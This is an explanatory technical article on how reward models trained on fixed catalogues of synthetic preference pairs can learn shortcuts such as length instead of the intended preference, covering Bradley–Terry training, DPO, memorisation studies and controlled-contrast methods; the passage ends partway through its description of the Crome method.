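# Reward models trained on a fixed catalogue of prompts and contrasts: distribution shift and whether the learned preferences generalise

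## How a catalogue of prompts and contrasts becomes a reward

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives a numerical score to a response to a request, with higher scores for better responses. Developers use these scores to shape what chatbots and other language models write. They use a learned score because honesty and tact are hard to state as rules that a computer can check, but people can often say which of two answers is more honest or tactful. The reward model learns from these comparisons.

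Many of the comparisons are now written by a language model rather than collected from people choosing between answers in ordinary use. A developer draws up a limited list of prompts, decides in what ways an answer to them can be better or worse, and has the language model write the examples. The reward model trained on these examples is then used to score answers to prompts, neither of which were on the list. This is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it is later used on. A preference generalises if it still favours the right answers after the shift.

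### From one pair to a score

A prompt is the text a user or developer gives a language model, and a response is what the model writes back. A preference pair consists of one prompt and two responses, one marked as better (chosen) and the other as worse (rejected). Suppose a patient asks whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with blood-pressure tablets. One response explains that it depends on the tablet and that some combinations can strain the kidneys, and suggests showing the packet to a pharmacist. The other is a confident yes. A developer who wants the model to be open about uncertainty marks the first response as chosen.

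A reward model usually starts as a language model. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the common design, in which a small extra layer converts the model's internal state at the end of the text into a single number. The input is one prompt with one response, so the model never compares two answers. Their scores are compared only during training, using a formula based on the work of the statisticians Bradley and Terry in 1952.

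In the original version of their model each competitor has a hidden strength, and the chance that a judge prefers one competitor to another is its share of the two strengths added together. If each strength is written as *e* raised to the power of a score *r*, that share depends only on the difference between the scores. For a prompt x, a chosen response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻:

P(y⁺ beats y⁻) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

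The function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, and the probability approaches 1 as the chosen response pulls ahead. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the average over all pairs of this loss:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

Here is the ibuprofen pair at three moments in an imagined training run, with natural logarithms.

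| Moment | Score of chosen | Score of rejected | Difference | P(chosen beats rejected) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.2 | 0.7 | −0.5 | 0.38 | 0.97 |
| Middle | 1.5 | −0.5 | 2.0 | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| End | 3.0 | −2.0 | 5.0 | 0.993 | 0.007 |

At the start, the confident yes has the higher score, so the formula gives the recorded choice a probability of only 0.38 and the loss is high. Training then raises the recorded choice's score and lowers the other. A pair's push on the difference between its scores equals one minus the probability in the table, so it falls from 0.62 to 0.12 to 0.007. Once the model confidently scores the recorded choice higher, the pair has little further effect on training.

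The absolute size of a score has no meaning in this scheme, because adding 100 to both scores in any row would change neither the probability nor the loss. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) states the general rule that two reward functions imply the same preferences if they differ only by an amount that depends only on the prompt. So if an answer to the ibuprofen question scores 3 and an answer to a question about sleep scores 1, those scores don't show that the ibuprofen answer is better.

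### From a score to a trained policy

The policy is the language model the developer is training. In reinforcement learning, the policy writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers normally subtract from the reward a penalty that grows as the policy's probabilities drift from those of the model it started as, called the reference model. Training then aims to maximise the average of r(x, y) minus β times that drift, measured as Kullback–Leibler divergence, where β sets how strict the penalty is. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and keeps its responses varied.

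Best-of-N sampling saves training compute by leaving the policy unchanged. The policy generates N responses to the same prompt, the reward model scores each one, and the user receives the response with the highest score.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, needs no separate reward model at all. They start from the penalised objective of reinforcement learning and work out which policy would be optimal for a given reward: it takes the reference model's probability for each response, multiplies it by e^(r/β), and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Turned round, the same equation expresses the reward through the policy:

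r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + a term that depends only on the prompt

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the policy writes response y to prompt x, and π_ref(y | x) is the same probability for the reference model. The last term is hard to compute, but it is the same for both responses in a pair, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. The difference then goes into the Bradley–Terry loss. This lets the developer train the policy directly on the pairs. The policy also serves as an implicit reward model, whose score for a response is β times the logarithm of the factor by which training has changed that response's probability.

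### Why developers work from a list

In the procedure that Rafailov and colleagues treat as standard, a language model writes two responses to each prompt and human labellers pick the one they prefer. *Limited Preference Data?* (2025) calls the cost of gathering these labels at scale a heavy bottleneck in building good reward models. Lambert estimates that, as of 2026, a single human preference costs $1 or more, sometimes above $10, while a judgement by a leading AI model costs less than a cent. At those rates, labelling 10,000 pairs would cost roughly $10,000 to $100,000 with people and under $100 with a model. These are one author's estimates, but the gap is so wide that model labels would still be cheaper even if the estimates were far off.

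Some behaviours are also so rare that they are hard to collect. If a chatbot bluffs about a drug interaction in one conversation out of 10,000, a developer has to search a million conversations to find about a hundred cases, and somebody with medical knowledge has to recognise them. Writing a hundred prompts likely to produce the bluff is much quicker.

Constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic, is an early example of both motives. Lambert calls it the earliest documented large-scale use of synthetic data for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the family that includes all the methods described here. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted to train a harmless assistant without asking people to label harmful answers. Crowdworkers trying to bait a model into harmful replies had written 42,496 prompts, and a language model, given a few examples,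 generated another 140,335. For each of these 182,831 prompts, the assistant wrote two responses and a second model judged which was better according to one of 16 written principles, picked at random. The team trained the reward model on these judgements together with 135,296 human comparisons on helpfulness. One reason they gave for the method was speed, because a developer who changes the objective can rewrite the principles instead of commissioning new labels.

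Bai and colleagues fixed the prompts and the standard of judgement in advance, but not how the two responses would differ. Both responses came from the same model and were labelled afterwards. Developers who want more control first decide on the contrast (the intended difference between the chosen and rejected responses) and which side of it will be labelled as chosen, then produce two responses that show it.

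Recent projects turn catalogues into training data in several ways. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) draws part of its training data from a collection of code pairs. The collection's makers planted bugs in programs, paired each broken version with a corrected one, and removed comments that gave the error away so that a model could not pick the right program by its style. *Open Character Training* (2025) instructs a teacher model to embody a written list of character traits when it writes the chosen responses for DPO. *TaP* (2025) generates preference data from a taxonomy, an organised scheme of topics, and uses the data for both reward models and DPO.

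Convincing worse answers are hard to produce, so the contrasts in a catalogue depend partly on what its makers can get a model to write. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) assembled 82,000 pairs from public and in-house sources, and sought some of its rejected responses from a strong model because a reward model can spot obviously weak text too easily. Asking strong models for subtly wrong answers did not work. Instead, *Nemotron-Cascade* had a model rewrite the prompt to be slightly off topic, then used the strong model's answer to the rewritten prompt as the rejected response to the original. Such a response is plausible and well written, but its flaw is that it answers a slightly different question, not that it contains a subtle error.

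Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has much noise and little bias, while synthetic preference data is "low-noise and high-bias". Human labellers disagree and make mistakes, but these errors partly cancel out over many labels. A model that writes 10,000 pairs to the same instructions is likely to repeat the same quirk in many of them, and adding more pairs from the same source will not remove it. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) make a related point about prompts for testing models. Hand-written and synthetic prompts let a tester probe known risks under controlled conditions, but they can be narrow and unrepresentative. A list of training prompts can be narrow for the same reasons.

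### The medical catalogue

A catalogue is the fixed list of prompts and contrasts from which a developer generates preference pairs. For example, a catalogue for a chatbot that answers health questions might contain 200 medical questions, including the ibuprofen question, and five contrasts. In the contrast that matters most here, the chosen response admits uncertainty and the rejected one bluffs. In the other four, the chosen response might ask for a missing detail rather than guess it, name the warning signs that call for a doctor rather than leave them out, correct a false belief in the question rather than go along with it, and use plain words rather than jargon.

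Matching every question with every contrast makes 1,000 combinations. A language model then writes each combination in ten different wordings, for a total of 10,000 preference pairs.

That number overstates how much the data covers, because the catalogue holds only 200 prompts and five contrasts. Ten more wordings of each combination would double the dataset without adding a new question or a new way for an answer to be bad. Repetition also undermines a common precaution against overfitting, which means fitting the peculiarities of the training examples. According to Lambert, developers usually train a reward model for only one pass over the data to prevent this. But in one pass over this dataset, the model trains on each question 50 times, each combination ten times and each contrast 2,000 times. Once it has fitted a few wordings of the ibuprofen pair, it will probably order the rest with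 confidence too, and then, by the arithmetic in the table above, training on them will change it very little.

The example is invented, but real datasets can also be built from short lists. In *RLCD*, Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) labelled response pairs according to how the responses were generated. They used slightly more than 40,000 prompts per task, but only 16 pairs of contrasting phrases for harmlessness and one for helpfulness. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI generated conversations from 15 traits and 12 subject areas, though they trained with written grading criteria rather than preference pairs.

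### Ranking pairs and behaving well

Whether the medical catalogue has worked depends on whether the reward model ranks new pairs correctly and whether the trained policy behaves well in new situations. These two questions are easy to confuse.

Even the question about ranking is ambiguous, because "new" may mean an eleventh wording of the ibuprofen question, a question outside the original 200, or a pair of answers in a style that the catalogue never used. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between testing a reward model on unused pairs from its own source, which are in-distribution, and testing it on another dataset, which is out-of-distribution. A good in-distribution result means that the model has learned the preferences in that source. Out-of-distribution testing checks whether those preferences are still useful when the prompts, response style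 or dataset quirks change.

A reward model could pass both tests and the policy might still behave badly. Ranking only requires choosing between two finished texts, while the policy has to produce its own from an enormous range of possible texts. Reinforcement learning moves the policy towards whatever scores highest in that range, including kinds of response that appear in no pair. Conversely, a reward model that misjudges some responses does no harm if the policy never writes anything like them.

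With DPO, the gap can occur within a single model. Suppose β = 0.1 and training has made the cautious ibuprofen answer about 7 times less likely than it was under the reference model, and the confident yes about 160,000 times less likely. The implicit scores are roughly −0.2 and −1.2. The cautious answer ranks higher, as it should, and the loss on the pair has dropped from 0.69 to 0.31. But the policy is now less likely to give the cautious answer than it was before training. The probability has moved to other responses, and the pair contains no information about their quality.

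## Why fitting the pairs does not settle which preference was learned

A reward model can rank every pair in the medical catalogue correctly and still score long answers above honest ones. This error would not show up in the training loss, which depends only on how far each chosen response outscores the rejected one. The problem is easiest to see in the simplest kind of reward model, where the score is a weighted sum.

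### Two features that always move together

Let φ(x, y) be a list of numbers, called features, that describe response y to prompt x. Here there are two features. The first is 1 if the response admits uncertainty and 0 if it doesn't, and the second is the response's length in units of 20 words. The score r(x, y) = w·φ(x, y) is the sum of each feature multiplied by its weight. Training adjusts the weights w.

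For each pair, let d be the features of the chosen response minus the features of the rejected one. The difference between the two scores is then w·d, and the loss is −log σ(w·d). Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, lowers the loss in small steps. With step size η, one step on one pair is:

change in w = η × (1 − σ(w·d)) × d

Each training step moves the weights along d, the difference in features between a chosen and a rejected response. The final weights are therefore the starting weights plus some combination of these differences. The set of all such combinations is called the span of the differences. If a feature never differs between chosen and rejected responses, it is zero in every d and its weight never changes. For example, if no response in the catalogue cites an invented study, training leaves this model's weight for citing invented studies unchanged. If two features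 always differ in the same ratio, training can only change their weights in that ratio.

Admitting uncertainty takes words, so suppose that in every pair the chosen response admits uncertainty, the rejected one doesn't, and the chosen one is 60 words longer. Every pair then has d = (1, 3), and training from zero gives weights proportional to (1, 3). When they reach (0.5, 1.5), the score difference on each training pair is 0.5 × 1 + 1.5 × 3 = 5, which gives the recorded choice a probability of 99%.

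When this model compares a short honest answer with a bluff that is 20 words longer, the difference is d = (1, −1), and the honest answer scores 0.5 − 1.5 = −1 relative to the bluff. The model therefore assigns a 73% probability to the bluff being preferred.

Many other weights would have fitted the training pairs equally well.

| Weights (uncertainty, length) | Score difference on the training pairs | Short honest answer minus longer bluff |
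|---|---|---|
| (5, 0) | 5 | 5 |
| (0.5, 1.5) | 5 | −1 |
| (0, 1.67) | 5 | −1.67 |
| (−1, 2) | 5 | −3 |

The first row is the preference the developer wanted. In the last row, the model penalises admitting uncertainty but has the same training loss. Length is a shortcut in this example, meaning a feature that predicts the training labels but is not the reason one response is better. The developer could tell the rows apart using pairs matched for length, but not by adding another 10,000 pairs with d = (1, 3).

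Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, treat the general case of linear rewards with fixed features and prove that the error in the fitted weights shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of comparisons. But they measure this error as the typical size of e·d over the pairs in the data, where e is the fitted weights minus the true ones and d is the difference in features between the two responses in a pair. If the true weights are (5, 0), training finds (0.5, 1.5), and d = (1, 3) for every pair, then e = (−4.5, 1.5) and e·d = −4.5 + 4.5 = 0, so the measured error is zero even though the weights are wrong. Zhu and colleagues also construct cases in which a policy that always picks the highest-scoring response falls short of the best policy by at least 0.1 on average, however many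 comparisons the developer collects.

The result also depends on the units. Counting length in units of 120 words instead of 20 gives the same training pairs d = (1, 0.5), and training from zero gives weights proportional to (1, 0.5). Weights of (4, 2) again give a training difference of 5. The short honest answer now differs from the longer bluff by (1, −0.17), so it wins by about 3.7, although the responses themselves have not changed. Gradient descent gives the most weight to the features whose values differ most within the pairs, so the learned preference depends on how the model represents a response as well as on the pairs.

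### When the pairs vary

Real pairs would not all have the same length gap. Suppose half have d = (1, 3) and half have d = (1, 1). Training can now reach any combination of the two weights, but infinitely many directions still rank every pair correctly. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) points out that some of the directions that fit such data generalise well and others do not.

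Gradient descent does have a favourite among them. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that it converges to the maximum-margin direction, the one that makes the smallest score difference in the data as large as possible for weights of a given overall size. According to *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (2018), this limit depends on neither the step size nor the starting weights. (The fitted weights keep growing, so eventually they swamp whatever the model started with.)

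In the example, the maximum-margin direction is (1, 1), which is determined entirely by the pairs with the smaller length gap. This is better than (1, 3), but it still only ties the short honest answer with the longer bluff. The first training step from zero follows the average difference, (1, 2), which scores the bluff higher. Soudry and colleagues show that training then approaches the maximum-margin direction very slowly, so a developer who makes one pass over the data will probably stop well short of it.

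### Scores for different prompts

Some features describe only the prompt, such as whether the question is about children. They are the same for both responses, so their entry in every d is zero. This is the linear case of the rule that adding an amount C(x) depending only on the prompt leaves the preferences unchanged. That rule is why the ibuprofen and sleep answers had no common scale.

The lack of a common scale causes problems when a developer compares or combines scores, for instance by deleting every answer that scores below 2. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) faced this problem in *Helping or Herding?* when they wanted to take the median or minimum score from several reward models. Those statistics are meaningless if each model has its own C(x), so they added a small penalty on the square of r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻), which pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

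The penalty makes scores from different models comparable, but only by convention. It centres a pair's scores on zero whether the answers are excellent and good or bad and dangerous. *ResponseRank* (2025) states that comparisons between scores are meaningful only for items or features linked by similar training comparisons. Every comparison in the medical catalogue is between two answers to the same question, so different questions can be linked only through features that their answers share.

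### What carries over to neural networks

A reward model built on a language model computes its own features, and training changes them, but part of the linear argument still holds exactly. The loss depends only on score differences, so any two networks that produce the same differences on the training pairs have the same loss, however they score other pairs. The final layer is usually linear too, so a training step on one pair moves that layer's weights along the difference between the network's internal states for the two responses.

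A feature that the pairs don't vary does not necessarily keep its weight in a network. The lower layers help score every response, so training on the ibuprofen pair can change how the network scores an invented citation. The data don't determine whether that change is an improvement. A developer also can't work out the learned preference in advance, as was possible with the weights (1, 3), because nobody has a list of the network's features and how far training moves each one.

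*Position* (2026) reports that theorists have extended the maximum-margin result to homogeneous deep networks, and that experiments on small image classifiers showed the predicted growth in margins. A network is homogeneous if multiplying all its weights by a constant multiplies its output by a fixed power of that constant. Standard language models don't strictly meet this condition. Even if they did, the solution that training approaches need not be the intended one, as the example with two kinds of pair shows.

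Eisenstein and colleagues tested how much the preference data leave undetermined. They pretrained five copies of T5, a Google language model, differing only in the random seed that sets the starting weights and the sample of training text. They then trained each copy five times on the same preference data, again changing only the seed. At the largest of three sizes (3 billion parameters), the 25 reward models averaged 71.4% accuracy on pairs of summaries not used in training, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. On a helpfulness dataset, they averaged 69.2%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points.

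The 25 reward models therefore looked the same on the usual test. But when the team used them to pick the best of 16 responses, two models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time, on both tasks and at all three sizes. Some disagreement is expected, since several of the 16 responses may be almost equally good. However, models from a different pretraining run than the model that picked the response also scored it markedly lower than models from the same run did. The preference data alone had not determined which preference each model learned, because the result also depended on the random seed used in pretraining.

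### Accurate reward models that teach the wrong behaviour

A reward model can pass its accuracy test and still be badly wrong. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) gave an early demonstration of this with simulated robots in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They chose tasks for which they already had a correct reward function, generated robot movements of varying quality, and used that function to label 52,326 pairs of movements. They trained a small neural network on the labels, then trained one robot policy on the learned reward and another on the correct one.

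| Task | Accuracy on unused pairs | Success rate with learned reward | Success rate with correct reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

On all three tasks the learned reward scored the bad policy higher than the good one, so reinforcement learning had not failed. On feeding, for example, the bad policy scored 277 and the good one 124. Tien and colleagues call this reward misidentification, where a learned reward has low test error but a policy that maximises it does badly by the correct reward. One cause is causal confusion, in which a model relies on something that correlates with the right answer in the training data but doesn't make it right.

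In the feeding task, the network confused two very similar measures. Most of the training movements brought the spoon towards the mouth from in front, where the distance from spoon to mouth and the signed difference in their positions (positive in front of the mouth, negative behind it) shrink together. The network learned to reward a lower signed difference rather than a shorter distance, so the score kept rising as the spoon went past the mouth and behind the patient's head. Almost no pair contained a movement that could distinguish the two rules, just as no pair in the linear example contained a short honest answer and a longer bluff.

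Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint angles, from the reward model greatly improved the policy on the reaching task. It did not help with feeding, where the misleading input was the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which the model needs. Developers therefore can't always remove a shortcut by deleting a feature, because the model may have learned the wrong function of a feature it needs. High validation accuracy did not guarantee a better policy either. With realistic noise added to the labels, some reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse policies than models with 98.5% that had trained on less data.

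Goal misgeneralisation is a related failure in the policy. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives the example of CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end during training, so agents could learn to run right instead of to get the coin. The reward in CoinRun was correct throughout, whereas in Tien's experiments the reward was wrong, so even a policy that learned the rewarded goal perfectly would have learned the wrong goal.

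These reward networks had two small hidden layers and no pretraining, and they scored a robot's movements. The results show that a network can be highly accurate on pairs not used in training and still have learned a badly wrong reward, but not how often this happens with a reward model built on a language model.

### What a reward model memorises

Evidence from language models suggests that some of the fit comes from memorization. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) stud 
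ies two collections of conversations in which people judged chatbot responses. PRISM has about 57,900 preference pairs, with responses from 21 different models. The part of COMMUNITY used in the paper has about 137,000 pairs, all with responses from a single model.

They trained the same reward model on 25 overlapping subsets of each collection. Each pair was in 20 of the subsets, and all of one person's pairs were included or left out together. To calculate a pair's counterfactual memorisation, they took the average probability that the 20 models trained on it assigned to the person's choice and subtracted the average from the five models not trained on it. If the averages are 0.95 and 0.93, the model would have got the pair right without training on it. If they are 0.95 and 0.30, it gets the pair right only because it trained on that pair or on others from the same person.

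To find out which pairs needed memorising, Verhoeven and colleagues described each response by 84 features, added the information that came with the datasets, and fitted a second model to predict memorisation from the differences between the two responses in each pair. These differences accounted for just over a third of the variation in memorisation.

Length behaved much like the shortcut in the linear example. On pairs they had not seen, the reward models tended to favour the longer or more complex response, and they had to memorise the exceptions where people had preferred the shorter one. In PRISM, the most heavily memorised pairs often had a very brief chosen response, sometimes a single word. Similarly, the models readily generalised to responses that did what the user asked, but had to memorise cases in which people preferred a refusal. Disclaimers in PRISM were also associated with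 more memorisation, which is a problem for the medical catalogue because a response that admits uncertainty often looks like a disclaimer.

A linear model with two weights cannot memorise exceptions, so it can fit a counterexample only by changing its general rule. A neural network can keep a rule such as "longer is better" and memorise each counterexample separately. Its accuracy on the training pairs will then be high, even though training on the counterexamples has done little to correct how it scores new ones.

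The models also memorised facts about how the datasets were made. In PRISM, the strongest predictor of memorisation was which chatbot had written each response. The reward models had learned to favour the style of certain chatbots, and they memorised many of the pairs in which a response from one of those chatbots was rejected. This could not happen in COMMUNITY, because one chatbot wrote every response. There, the models memorised the preferences of people with at most a secondary education. The researchers found no difference in these people's English or their topics, but almost all of them had joined in a second wave of recruitment.

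A synthetic catalogue can have a much stronger version of the chatbot effect, although it has no recruitment waves. In PRISM the favoured chatbots sometimes lost, but if one model writes all the chosen responses in a catalogue and another writes all the rejected ones, the writer's style predicts every label and the reward model has no exceptions to memorise. The same could happen if a single model writes both, with one instruction for good answers and another for bad ones.

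Verhoeven and colleagues put the most emphasis on their finding that the models memorised easy pairs, those where people had a clear preference. They think an ideal model would get these right from general rules and memorise only close calls. The PRISM result is hard to interpret because the training objective included the size of each person's preference, but the same pattern appeared in COMMUNITY, where the objective did not include it.

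The study has other limits. Its reward models were built on a language model with 1 billion parameters, and a check with 3 billion gave similar results but used fewer runs. Only about 2% of the parameters were trainable. Training lasted for three passes, although accuracy on pairs not used in training was best after one, so a normally trained reward model would probably memorise less. Only five models were used to estimate performance on each unseen pair, so the figures for individual pairs are noisy. Some features are associated with memorisation, but the study did not show that they cause it. The data came from people, whereas synthetic pairs are more repetitive and more consistently labelled, so the proportions of rule and memory may differ for them.

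### Scores that hardly depend on the question

Both features in the linear example, length and admitting uncertainty, depend only on the answer, not the prompt. That model would therefore give the cautious ibuprofen answer the same score if the question were how many milligrams are in a gram. If caution is right for every prompt in the catalogue, no training pair would reveal the problem.

Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* that ordinary preference data encourage reward models to ignore the prompt. Each pair usually contains two responses that appear nowhere else in the dataset, so a model can reduce its loss by judging the responses alone. The researchers tested a published reward model, QRM-Llama3-8B, by replacing the prompts in two of its training datasets with random ones. Both responses now answered the wrong question,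 so there would usually be little reason to prefer either. But the differences between their scores stayed centred on the original values.

Part of this is legitimate, since a garbled answer is worse than a clear one whatever the question. To measure how much of a score works this way, Mao and colleagues write the reward as a sum:

r(x, y) = r₁(x, y) + r₂(y)

The reward score is split into a prompt-free part r₂, which depends only on the response, and a prompt-related part r₁, which is the rest. Many such splits are possible, so choosing one requires a rule. For a given pair of responses, the rule uses the score differences under many prompts that the responses might have answered, weighted by how likely each prompt is. The prompt-free difference is the amount to subtract from each score difference so that the remaining preference averages 50:50 across those prompts.

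Suppose a reward model scores a cautious answer above a blunt one by 4 on a question about ibuprofen and by 2 on a question about milligrams in a gram, and the two questions are equally likely. The prompt-free difference is 3, because subtracting 3 from each difference leaves 1 and −1, and the preference probabilities for those average to one half. Most of the apparent judgement about ibuprofen was a general preference for caution. If the differences had been 4 and −4, the prompt-free difference would have been zero.

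The team then used the split to choose pairs for each training step. They trained on pairs whose prompt-free difference was small and postponed many of the others, to give the model less chance to reinforce a preference that doesn't depend on the prompt. With 300,000 pairs from a public collection and an 8-billion-parameter base model, average accuracy on RewardBench, a separate set of test pairs, rose from 72% to 82%. With a 7-billion-parameter base model, it rose from 66% to 75%.

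They also built a dataset in which the better response depended on the prompt. They copied half of the original pairs, added an instruction to each copied prompt asking for the shortest or longest possible answer, and reversed the label so that the originally rejected response became the better one. A model that used the prompts could have fitted both versions. In ordinary training, adding these pairs lowered the RewardBench average from 52.0% to 46.4%, and the prompt-free part of the reward came to favour the responses that people had originally rejected. Prioritising pairs brought the average back to 51.6%. These models had only 1 billion parameters and their scores are close to the 50% that guessing would give, so the size of the effect means little. Its direction still matters for catalogue makers, because varying the prompt so that the right answer changes does not guarantee that a reward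 model will learn to use the prompt.

Mao and colleagues acknowledge that a real reward may not divide neatly into a sum, so they don't use the prompt-related part as a score on its own. The gains on RewardBench are evidence that the method helps, but not that the split measures exactly what its name suggests.

### Does pretraining favour the intended reading?

One objection is that a reward model starts as a language model already trained on a great deal of text about honesty, medicine and bluffing. If "admits uncertainty" is already a prominent feature inside the network and "60 words longer" is a faint one, training will put most of its weight on the first. The linear example shows how this could work, since changing the units of length made the honest answer score higher even though the pairs stayed the same. Some experiments in which narrow training produced broad changes in behaviour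 also support the objection.

Pretraining favours the intended feature in a particular catalogue only if that feature differs more between chosen and rejected responses, as the network represents them, than any shortcut that varies with it. This condition is hard to meet because pretrained networks also represent length, tone and agreement with the user well. The learned feature also has to be the one the developer meant. A model told to write answers that admit uncertainty will tend to write "it depends" and "you may want to check", so a feature for hedging phrases would differ between the responses as reliably as one for honest doubt, and pretraining could favour either.

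The reply is strongest against the robot experiments, where the networks had no pretraining. It is weaker against Verhoeven and colleagues, whose reward models started from a pretrained language model and still relied on length and compliance. And if pretraining does fill in what the pairs leave open, different pretraining will fill it in differently, and at most one of two conflicting readings can be the one the developer intended. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models built on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma differed systematically in their values. The differences persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models and controlled for the source and quantity of the preference data, and they matched differences already present in the base models.

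The T5 experiment makes this difficulty sharper, because models with different seeds disagreed on new responses even though they shared an architecture and a source of pretraining text. The disagreement persisted as the models grew from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. Today's leading models are far larger and may represent honesty more distinctly, which would make the reply stronger for them. But they may also represent a writer's style more distinctly, which would make the shortcut easier to learn in a catalogue where style predicts every label.

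## What a controlled contrast holds fixed and what it misses

The two-weight reward model rewarded length because its pairs never separated length from admitting uncertainty. Developers can try to separate the two with controlled contrasts, which are pairs whose responses differ in the intended respect and as little as possible in others. For the ibuprofen question, a controlled contrast might pair a cautious answer with a bluff of the same length and tone, by the same writer.

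The two answers in an ordinary pair are sampled separately, so they may differ in accuracy, length and layout at once, and the label doesn't show which difference mattered. In the notation of the linear example, *d* has many non-zero entries for an ordinary pair and only one for a perfect controlled contrast.

A controlled contrast also differs from a strict causal counterfactual. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh et al., 2025) describes the ideal counterfactual of an answer as what would have resulted from changing one attribute while everything else that produced the answer stayed the same. That result includes the side effects of the change. If admitting uncertainty would have taken the writer 60 more words, the strict counterfactual is 60 words longer, whereas a controlled contrast tries to remove the extra length. In practice, developers cannot generate ideal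 counterfactuals for text, so they approximate them with language models.

### Two prompts that differ by a word

RLCD, the method of Yang and colleagues, controls the contrast through the prompt. The researchers make two copies of a conversation up to the point where the assistant replies. Just before the reply, they insert a short description, such as "harmless response" in one copy and "harmful response" in the other. The same language model continues both copies. The reply from the "harmless" copy is labelled as chosen and the reply from the "harmful" copy as rejected, without anyone comparing them.

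The researchers follow two rules when writing the descriptions. One description should push towards the desired attribute more than the other, and the two should otherwise look as alike as possible, so that the replies differ little in anything else. The researchers suggest that the second rule often deserves more attention, because even a small hint in the prompt produces a clear contrast.

One experiment compared a reward model trained on opposed prompts with one trained on ordinary pairs labelled by a language model, testing both on 2,000 pairs labelled by people. When a 7-billion-parameter model produced the training data, the opposed-prompt model agreed with people on 52.4% of harmlessness pairs and 64.4% of helpfulness pairs, compared with 35.6% and 60.6% for the other. When a 30-billion-parameter model produced the data, the opposed-prompt model still agreed with people more often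 on harmlessness (55.9% to 45.7%), but the two were nearly equal on helpfulness (66.7% to 66.2%).

Much of this advantage seems to come from the labels. Yang and colleagues also kept the opposed-prompt replies but had the language model relabel them. With the 7-billion-parameter model, GPT-4 preferred the policy trained on the original labels in 86% of harmlessness comparisons. With the larger model, the figure fell to 55%, and on a story-outlining task GPT-4 preferred the policy trained on the new labels 64% of the time. Labelling replies by the prompt that produced them works better than having a weak model judge them, but the benefit shrinks as the model improves.

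Similar prompts could also produce different replies. In early runs, descriptions that mentioned politeness led the policy to open most replies with "Thank you" or "Sorry", an easy way to raise its reward, so the researchers removed many of those mentions. When the descriptions covered harmlessness alone, the policy often produced harmless replies that were irrelevant to the conversation.

### Revising one answer into a better one

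Contrastive revision creates a preference pair by revising an existing answer. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a version called CLAIR. The model to be trained, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, first answers a prompt. A stronger model, GPT-4-turbo, then makes the answer clearer, more correct and more engaging, with instructions to copy everything that needs no correction. The revision is the chosen response and the original is the rejected one. In one pair, the original answer miscounts the Paris restaurants in a table as two, and the revision corrects this to three. The team discarded badly formatted revisions and those that changed the length too much, which left 29,000 pairs from 32,000 prompts.

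These revisions are minimal only in comparison with other response pairs. On average, the two responses in a CLAIR pair shared 43% of the distinct tokens (words or pieces of words) that appeared in either, compared with 39% for two ordinary samples from Llama and 24% when GPT-4-turbo wrote the chosen response from scratch.

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trained policies directly on the pairs, with no separate reward model. They measured the change on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers. Llama scored 41.45% on it before this training. The figures below are from the best of 18 checkpoints in each run, so they are all biased upward. APO-zero is their own training objective, which explicitly raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one.

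| How the pairs were made | Change with APO-zero | Change with DPO |
|---|---|---|
| CLAIR revisions | +7.65 | +0.55 |
| Two samples from Llama, judged by GPT-4-turbo | +4.65 | +4.00 |
| Llama's answer against a new one by GPT-4-turbo | −1.70 | −5.00 |

The first and last rows are the best evidence here for controlling the contrast. GPT-4-turbo wrote the chosen responses in both, but its revisions helped and its fresh answers hurt. The benefit also depends on the training method. With DPO, which can make even the chosen response less likely, the ordinary samples did better than the revisions.

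CLAIR limits how much of the answer changes, but not which qualities change. One revision may fix an error, simplify a sentence and add some enthusiasm, and the label doesn't distinguish between these changes.

### One quality at a time, with ties

Srivastava and colleagues designed Crome to isolate single attributes of an answer. A language model lists the attributes that should determine an answer's quality, such as factual accuracy and relevance. It then rewrites an existing answer to improve or worsen one attribute, changing the rest as little as possible. An improved answer is labelled better than the original, and a degraded one worse.

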